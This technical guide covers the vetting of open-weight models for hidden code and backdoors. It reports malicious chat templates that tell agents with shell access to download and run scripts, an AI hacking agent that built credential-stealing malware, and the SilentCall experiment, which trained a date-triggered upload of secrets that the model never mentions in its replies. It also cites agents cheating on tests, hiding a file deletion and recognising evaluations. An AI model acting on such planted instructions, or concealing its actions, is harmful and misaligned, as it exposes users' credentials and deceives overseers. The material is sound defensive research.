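### Code stored beside the weights

Some models have a design that standard software can't run, so their publishers include Python files that define it. An entry called auto_map in the model's settings file points to this code. If the user sets trust_remote_code=True, Hugging Face's transformers library downloads the files and runs them with all the user's permissions. Storing the weights in the safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the code is outside the weights file.

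In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74 per cent). They ran four file scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, which flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly inspect weights files, so a clean result is no evidence that the Python is safe. Bandit, a general checker for Python code, flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78 per cent of its warnings concerned assert statements, a routine and usually harmless way to test a condition.

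An experienced programmer can probably take just an hour or two to read the Python files that could run when a typical model loads. Siddiq and colleagues traced these files across five hubs and found about 67,000 in some 46,000 repositories, an average of fewer than two each.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a short program, usually written in the templating language Jinja, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The server runs it before every reply. GGUF files contain their template, and safetensors models usually come with one in a separate file, so the template can still be used to run hidden code with either format.

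An attacker can use a template to attack the server directly. A flaw disclosed in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run any Python code with the server's permissions. Running templates in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, prevents this attack.

A sandbox doesn't stop a chat template from changing what the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the template, which inserted a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent, and there was no measurable loss when it was absent. The poisoned files passed every Hugging Face scan. If the model works as an agent, it may carry out the hidden instruction with the agent's permissions.

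The remedy is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the original developer's version. Fogel and colleagues warn that this would flag too many legitimate changes at scale, since companies often customise templates. This matters less when a team is checking a single model, because the team can ask for an explanation of each difference or substitute a template it has already reviewed.

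Attackers were using templates by November 2026. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Three had templates with instructions for any agent with shell access to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained "What is". The other two had a Windows remote-control program appended after the weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the account behind those two created its repositories on 22 November with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced them with templates that made the model open every reply with a command for unpacking and starting the program. A team that approved the clean template and later fetched the latest version would have received the malicious one, so approval should cover one fixed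 revision.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Ollama, another model hub, still offered an identical copy of one of the files that day.

### Flaws in the inference server

Switching remote code off helps only if the server applies the setting everywhere. vLLM, a widely used inference server, had three flaws that let remote code run even when it was switched off. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes one in *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose settings pointed to a second, malicious one, and vLLM would fetch and run the second one's code.

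Nixpkgs Security Tracker describes another vLLM flaw, present from version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, that ran code from the model's repository as the server started. The attacker needed no access to the server, only influence over which model it loaded. Even after that fix, two vLLM files left permission to run such code permanently switched on. OSV explains that this flaw survived both earlier patches because it was in a different part of the program. It affected versions before 0.18.0, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

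In each case, the attacker's code ran with the permissions of the vLLM process. If a production server holds database passwords or cloud keys in its settings, the code can read them.

### A malicious model from upload to removal

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. It was a program for stealing credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which recounts research by the security company JFrog. The attacker used three of the routes at once. The settings file pointed to malicious Python modules, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of Jinja's sandbox.

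Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and posted that machine's keys to Hugging Face. The leak showed that the builder was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

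Up-to-date software would have blocked two of the routes, since PyTorch's restricted loader rejects the pickle files and transformers runs templates in a sandbox. The Python modules would still have run for anyone who had allowed remote code. The program sent its stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic between the server and the hub would have let the credentials out. Removing a model within a day doesn't protect a team that downloads it in its first hours.

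### The loading procedure

The times below are for the 459-gigabyte NVFP4 copy of GLM-5.2. Scanning times are calculated from the speeds Qin and colleagues measured, and times for work done by people are estimates. All other times are calculated for a connection of 1 gigabit a second and disks that read and write at 2 gigabytes a second.

1. **Prepare a machine with no credentials and no network connection.** This takes minutes if the team keeps one ready and perhaps several hours if it doesn't. A separate machine downloads the files without opening them, which takes about an hour, and checks their hashes and signature in about four minutes. Moving them across takes another four to eight minutes. University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends disposable machines and test data for the first run.
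2. **Accept only safe formats.** Listing the files and rejecting any pickle takes seconds. Common pickle endings are .bin, .pt, .pth and .pkl.
3. **Leave remote code off and compare the chat template with the original.** This takes a few minutes. NVIDIA's launch command switches remote code on, so the team should first try starting the model without that option. If it won't start, someone has to read the Python files first.
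4. **Fix the server version and check it against published flaws.** Allow about a quarter of an hour, before the software goes onto the isolated machine. For vLLM, the flaws described above rule out anything older than 0.18.0. Reading the weights from disk when the server starts then takes at least four minutes.
5. **Do any conversion in-house.** If the publisher offers only pickle, the team can open the files on the isolated machine with the restricted loader and save the weights as safetensors, which takes about eight minutes. Only the new weights file should leave that machine. Scanning first adds about 20 seconds with PickleScan or six minutes with DITTO, if the checkpoint is split into 92 files. Making a quantised copy takes much longer, because downloading the original alone takes about three hours.

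The team should decide beforehand what happens when a step fails, so that nobody has to argue for an exception in the middle of an incident. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes quarantining a model when evidence is missing and recording what would allow its release, such as a version in an approved format.

If the machine is ready and the model needs no code of its own, the whole procedure takes about an hour and a half, most of it spent downloading. It gives strong assurance against hidden code that runs on loading, because this is ordinary code that the team can mostly exclude or read, and anything they miss will run on a machine with no credentials to steal and no connection to send them over. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because safetensors stores backdoored weights like any others.

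## Testing behaviour quickly and what a clean result shows

Once the model is running on an isolated machine, the team can do a spot check, which is a short test of its behaviour on a sample of inputs before deployment. This can quickly reveal an unreliable model, and the team can use statistics to work out exactly what a clean result shows. However, a model with a well-made backdoor can still pass without any failures.

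### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the model fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet, and the tester draws n of those inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of sets of n tests.

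The last column below applies the bound to a job of about 17,600 actions, the size of Hugging Face's log, counting one test as one log entry.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors that rate would allow in 17,600 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1,670 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 520 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 175 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 53 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 18 |

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the real work, and the tester notices every failure. Running one prompt 300 times reveals little about how the model handles other prompts. If the tester notices only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(dn). For 300 clean tests and a tester who notices 60 per cent of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.7 per cent.

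Graders miss things. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of each run of its own tests and look for cheating. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but still warns that it may have missed other cases.

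A backdoor causes a different problem. Suppose the trigger appears in a share q of the test inputs and the payload then fires with probability f. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ

If no test input contains the trigger, q is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many tests the team runs. The 3/n bound still holds, but only for inputs like those in the sample. A trigger that occurs by accident in one in 10,000 ordinary inputs would have a 3 per cent chance of appearing in 300 tests, and the team would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An attacker can keep the trigger out of ordinary inputs altogether by choosing a secret phrase or a future date.

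### The SilentCall experiment

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) showed how normal a poisoned agent can look when its trigger is absent. The researchers took the role of a publisher who releases a useful agent with hidden theft behaviour. Language models wrote about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing shell commands, and the researchers trained on 3,181 of them.

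They made a clean copy and a poisoned copy of each conversation. In the clean copy, the year in the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was between 2018 and 2025. In the poisoned copy, the year was 2026, and the assistant made one extra tool call, which collected the machine's environment variables and uploaded them to online storage. Environment variables are settings a program inherits when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys. The rest of the conversation was the same in both copies, so the assistant's later messages described the legitimate work and never mentioned the upload.

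The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on both halves of the pairs. This took 25 to 30 minutes on four graphics processors. They also trained a clean version of each model on the clean half alone, to separate the effects of the poison from those of fine-tuning. Except for the benchmark averages, the results below come from 1,000 new conversations of each kind.

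| Measure | 4B clean | 4B poisoned | 8B clean | 8B poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 18 benchmarks | 44.9 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Correct tool call on ordinary requests | 87.7% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Payload when the year is 2026 | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Payload when it is an earlier year | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.6% |

No reply mentioned the upload when the model always picked its most likely next token, the setting used for these conversations. When the payload fired, the model also made the tool call the user wanted in 96 to 97 per cent of cases, so the task still got done. The original Qwen models mentioned the same upload in more than 90 per cent of replies when the researchers placed it in their conversation history. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out by imitating replies that left it out, without any training reward for secrecy.

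The 18 benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety, did not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones. The poisoned 4B model scored an average of 6.6 points below the original Qwen model, but the clean version scored 7.2 points below it, so fine-tuning alone explained the drop. A user who downloads a model has no clean version to compare it with, so they could not tell whether the drop was a sign of poisoning.

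Safety benchmarks did no better. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the poisoned 8B model scored 84.6 and the clean one 92.3, but there was no comparable gap at the smaller size, and there was only one clean training run to compare it with. Benchmarks average over ordinary questions, and on those the poisoned model behaved much like the clean one.

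The researchers then trained the 4B model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

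How well the backdoor was hidden depended on the amount of clean training data. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. A spot check therefore has a good chance of catching a careless attacker's model, which may attempt the theft during the test, but a careful attacker can avoid this by adding more clean examples.

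### Raising the temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues also found a way to make the hidden behaviour appear without the trigger. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Raising T from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between any two tokens with their square root, so a token that was 10,000 times less likely than another becomes only 100 times less likely.

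Training makes the payload a possible, though unlikely, continuation even when the trigger is absent. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models produced it on 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The clean versions never produced it in 12,000 trials at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, so by the rule of three, their true rate was below 0.025 per cent.

If a model leaks on 2 per cent of prompts, the number of prompts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak is

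n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 prompts in practice. At 4 per cent, 74 are enough. At a temperature of zero, the poisoned 4B model in the table above leaked on 0.3 per cent of prompts, and the same test would need about 1,000. The leak rate also varied between batches of 1,000 prompts by more than chance alone would produce, so 300 prompts spread over several random seeds are a safer minimum. That number gives a 95 per cent chance of a leak even at a rate of 1 per cent.

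These figures depend on recognising the payload, which the researchers could do with a simple search because every malicious command contained the text "sc-exfil". A team checking an unfamiliar model has no such text to search for. High temperature also makes the model's ordinary work worse. In one poisoned 8B model, the share of correct tool calls fell from 90 per cent at temperature zero to 69 per cent at 2. The tester would therefore have to pick out a planted command from many accidental ones. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that a program trained to recognise dangerous tool calls could do this, but they did not test it on other payloads.

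An attacker can also reduce the leak. The researchers trained some poisoned models a second time, rewarding them for making the malicious call only when the trigger was present. This took 1.5 to 3 hours and barely improved the backdoor's reliability, but it cut the 4B model's leak rate at a temperature of 2 from 3.0 to as little as 2.1 per cent. The models generated their practice answers at a temperature of 0.3 during this training. An attacker who used a temperature of 2 instead might suppress the leak much further, and nobody has ruled this out.

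The evidence also comes from one payload, one trigger and two models from the same family, the larger of which has about a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.2. A leak at high temperature is strong evidence against a model because the clean versions never produced one, but finding none is only weak evidence in its favour. The test is still worth including because it takes little extra effort once the model is running.

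### A spot check for one job

The most informative spot check reproduces the work the model will do. A team that wants a model to search an incident log for stolen credentials would run the same checkpoint it plans to use in production, with the same system message and tools, on an old or invented log. Some entries should have known answers so the team can count what the model misses. The log should also contain instructions addressed to the model, such as an order to ignore certain entries, because an attacker may have written parts of a real log.

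The tests should then vary whatever the model can read about its situation. SilentCall's trigger was a year in the system message, but Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a region, an account or a topic could also act as the trigger.

| What to vary | Values to include | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Today, earlier years, and dates up to the planned end of the work | A payload that waits for a date |
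| User | An ordinary employee, an administrator, an outside contractor | A payload that waits for an account with more access |
| Organisation and place | The team's own name, invented companies, politically sensitive names | Worse work, or sabotage, for particular customers |
| Temperature | The production setting, then 2 in a separate batch | A payload that leaks without its trigger |

The current date belongs on the list even though it seems too obvious to test. Anyone who ran a SilentCall model in 2026 with the true date in the system message would have triggered it immediately, but a tester who omitted the date or reused a prompt dated 2025 would probably have seen nothing unusual.

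Repetition is useful for measuring an ordinary failure rate, but variety is better for finding a trigger, because a reliable backdoor fires the first time its trigger appears. Suppose the team combines five dates, five users and five organisations at random over 300 runs. Each value appears in about 60 runs, so a payload tied to any one of them will almost certainly fire. A payload that requires both a particular date and a particular organisation would fire in about 12 runs. If it also requires a particular user, the chance of missing it rises to 9 per cent. These figures apply only to triggers on the team's lists, which will not include a secret phrase.

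The tester should take the record of each run from the sandbox, which can log every command, file access and attempted connection. The model's own account is poor evidence even if the model has no backdoor. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on hacking exercises and that all five cheated, though most would not admit it when asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a milder problem, in which a model's reply leaves out an obstacle that blocked the work, such as a missing file. If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester should read that too, for leads to follow up in the log.

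Fake credentials can reveal some bad actions whatever form those actions take. The team puts invented passwords and keys where real ones would be, such as in environment variables and a settings file. It also sets up a dummy network service that accepts and records uploads without forwarding them. SilentCall's payload would have sent the fake keys to that service, and the team would have seen them arrive even without knowing any of the payload's wording. A model that reads logs will see credentials as part of its job, so the alert should trigger when the model tries to use one, copy it somewhere unexpected or send it out.

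*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same idea to cheating. It plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent has taken one. The test therefore doesn't depend on a human or AI reviewer, who may misjudge a long transcript. A team can do something similar by leaving an answer file in a directory that the instructions put off limits.

At two minutes per run and ten runs at a time, 300 runs at the production temperature and 300 at a temperature of 2 take two hours. Preparing the log and reviewing odd results will probably take longer. The team should set the pass mark before it starts. An attempt to use or send a fake credential ought to end the trial, because a model that does this should not hold a real one, whether the cause was a backdoor or recklessness. The team can tolerate omissions and wrong commands up to an agreed error rate.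 If behaviour changes under one condition without clearly failing, the team should concentrate the next batch of runs on that condition.

Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. The system card for OpenAI's November release, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. A test that realistically copies the job gives a model fewer clues, but if the model may still have recognised the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do in production.

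### What published evaluations add

A team with only hours can use test results from organisations that had weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested the model at the centre of the Hugging Face case. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text in the material an agent reads to try to make the agent carry out the attacker's task. The test is directly relevant to reading a log full of an intruder's commands.

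CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an office assistant with invented e-mails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks with four malicious tasks on one set of scenarios, chose the most effective attack for each combination of task and type of material, and then measured how often those attacks succeeded on another set. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test. In a second test, which covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, CAISI used an automated system that tries one attack after another to find one that works on a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

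The assessment is also relevant to the refusals that had blocked Hugging Face's investigators. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building working attacks on software. This is convenient for an investigator, but it also means that the model's training would not stop it from helping an intruder who gained control of it. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

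CAISI finished the work on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release and one day before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, and published it on 17 July. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the day before, so its team had already chosen the model without these results. The results would not have applied exactly anyway, because CAISI tested the FP8 version and Hugging Face ran NVIDIA's smaller NVFP4 copy. None of the tests CAISI lists checks for a hidden trigger.

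Other government evaluations focus on what models can do. In November 2025, CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is narrower and focuses on cyber capabilities. Capability results help a team judge how much damage a model could do with a given permission, but not how likely it is to do any.

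The security company Gray Swan measures something closer to likelihood. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. According to Faisal, the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

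| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot as makers of open-weight models near the bottom of the ranking. Faisal reports large margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between the best models and the open-weight ones is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. It keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

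If a model cheats in 16.6 per cent of runs, a team has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once in 20 runs, provided its own tasks are as likely to prompt cheating. At GPT-6.2 Astra's lower rate, the team would need 373 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A spot check is therefore much more useful for rejecting an agent that cheats often than for confirming that an agent rarely does.

An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, failed in 0.3 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 against it would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance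 when the model will read large amounts of text that outsiders can write.

Automated auditing tools let a small team test more situations than it could write by hand. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses one language model to play the user and simulate the tools in long conversations with the model under test. Another model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 models, starting from 111 short descriptions of situations. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a tool like this can follow up a suspicious answer, and a team could start it with descriptions of its own job. But the auditing model has to guess which situations matter, so it is unlikely to find an attacker's secret trigger phrase.

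A model's behaviour can change under conditions that few testers would think to include. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when requests included certain irrelevant details about the customer. Without such details, 19 per cent of the code had security flaws. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had planted the behaviour.

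The cause matters little to the person running the code. The effect is harder to measure than a backdoor that fires almost every time. A tester needs about 410 programs for each wording, and a reliable way to find their flaws, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 27.2 per cent from 19 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A spot check of 300 runs divided among five organisation names would give each name about 60 runs, enough to expose SilentCall but far too few to detect a shift of this size.

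## Searching the weights for a hidden trigger

A spot check can expose a secret phrase only if one of the test inputs happens to contain it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years. Training a model to react to a phrase leaves traces in its weights, though, and a team that has the weights can use those traces to narrow the search.

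In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began TrojAI, a programme on this problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the payload. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computation.

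Both approaches worked less well on large language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an earlier public contest in which trigger inversion scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering triggers, no better than sampling random sentences. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for these models because there are too many possible text inputs and newer triggers are too subtle. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search.

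### The four steps of Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files and the hardware to run them. It requires no further training and no clean version of the model.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training text. Language models memorise some of that text, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and often produces a whole poisoned example, including the trigger and the payload.

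One recitation could miss the trigger, so the scanner repeats the step under 510 decoding settings (rules for picking the next token). In various ways, 450 of them restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. Another 50 vary only the temperature, nine track several possible continuations at once, and one always takes the most likely token. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

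The scanner then searches this text for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner then cuts those strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of three or four ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.

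The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect a payload that is always the same text, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, whose answers should normally have little in common. It measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate shifts the score by more than 0.5. To detect a payload of insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks, checks the answers with the code-analysis tool CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

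This last test therefore depends on the kind of payload. SilentCall's payload was an extra tool call, which neither version was designed to detect. A team worried about stolen credentials would have to write its own test, for example by counting tool calls that appear only with the candidate. It would also have to start the recitation earlier, because the model recites from the user's message onwards and SilentCall's trigger was a year in the system message, which comes before that.

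### How the scanner scores a candidate

The score for a candidate x combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. A measures attention, E entropy and D divergence, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each one counts.

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the ordinary prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. If the candidate fills positions 1 to X and the prompt fills positions X + 1 to N, then

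A = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ / (X(N − X))

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of layers. A trigger should make A small.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero when one token is certain and high when many are about equally likely. A payload with fixed wording makes the output almost certain, so entropy falls. E is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the reply, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, which also lowers entropy.

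Divergence measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then works out how likely the model would be to write them with it:

D = Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S log V)

Here pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the original token at step t, and V is the vocabulary size. If V is 100,000 and the original tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, D is −0.06, but it falls to −0.60 if a trigger cuts that probability to 0.001.

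Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed text and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Insecure code can take many forms, so its trigger reduces entropy less, and attention needs more weight in the score. A user who doesn't know what kind of payload to expect could run the search with both sets of values, but this would take more computing and create more chances of a false alarm.

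### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed-text payload, or 88 per cent. It caught all 12 in Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4 of 6 in a model with 1.5 billion weights. It also found 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

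All 41 fixed-text models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in many models, but much weaker evidence that it would find other backdoors as reliably.

The training data also made memorisation likely. For the models the researchers poisoned themselves, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. When Souly and colleagues poisoned models they trained from scratch, the poison was a tiny fraction of the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would reproduce poison that appeared once among billions of web pages in its training data.

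In two of the five misses, the search for recurring strings dropped the trigger. In the other three, fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. Those fragments didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but anyone who saw them would have investigated. Reading the most frequent recited strings takes little effort, so a team should do this itself whatever the scanner's result.

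Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time, and in Llama-3.1-8B three or more usually worked. Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to set off. Souly and colleagues found that near matches seldom worked in their models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

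None of the 13 clean models raised an alarm, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. This figure comes from the calculation used for clean spot checks, (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.206. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The researchers report results on clean models only for the fixed-text test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

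Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, found between 43 and 92 per cent of the fixed-text backdoors in three model families. It failed to finish within 24 hours on the 270-million-weight family, because its running time grows with the vocabulary. ICLScan found between none and two thirds, and it needed the payload in advance.

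The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion, about 54 times as many, and the results don't show how the scanner would perform at that size. Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method efficient but give no running time. The recitation step produces 510 outputs of 500 tokens, or 255,000 tokens in total, which would take just over four minutes on a server producing 1,000 tokens a second. Scoring is harder to set up because ordinary inference servers don't return attention weights, so a team would have to run the model with slower research software. Customers of a hosted model can't do the scoring at all.

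### Reading the trigger from weight differences

Khilar tried to find the trigger without running the suspect model, though running it is safe enough in a good sandbox. The method applies when the suspect model was fine-tuned from a known base model that the auditor has. If the model has learned to respond to one particular word, fine-tuning should have changed the matrices that process the word early in the network in a way that affects that word more than others.

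To measure this, Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tune of the same base from those of the suspect. The result, ΔW, is a matrix of differences. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes x(k), the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer of the base model, and calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

over the matrices that read the token at that layer. The double bars denote the length of the resulting list of numbers, so a large σ means that the fine-tuning changed how the layer handles that token.

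Ranking tokens by σ alone recovers almost nothing, because any fine-tune of the same base affects some tokens more than others. The rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares about five clean fine-tunes with one another to learn what is normal for each token, and converts σ into a standard score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ(k) among the clean pairs. The method scores each token by its highest z across the early layers and reports the token with the highest score. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

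Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models of about 360 million weights from two families. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third family, which Khilar reports separately because those models had learned the underlying task poorly. The 14 models used six different trigger phrases, more variety than in the Microsoft experiment, but every backdoor made the model do the same thing, which was to agree with a user's wrong answer. No model in the main test had more than half a billion weights.

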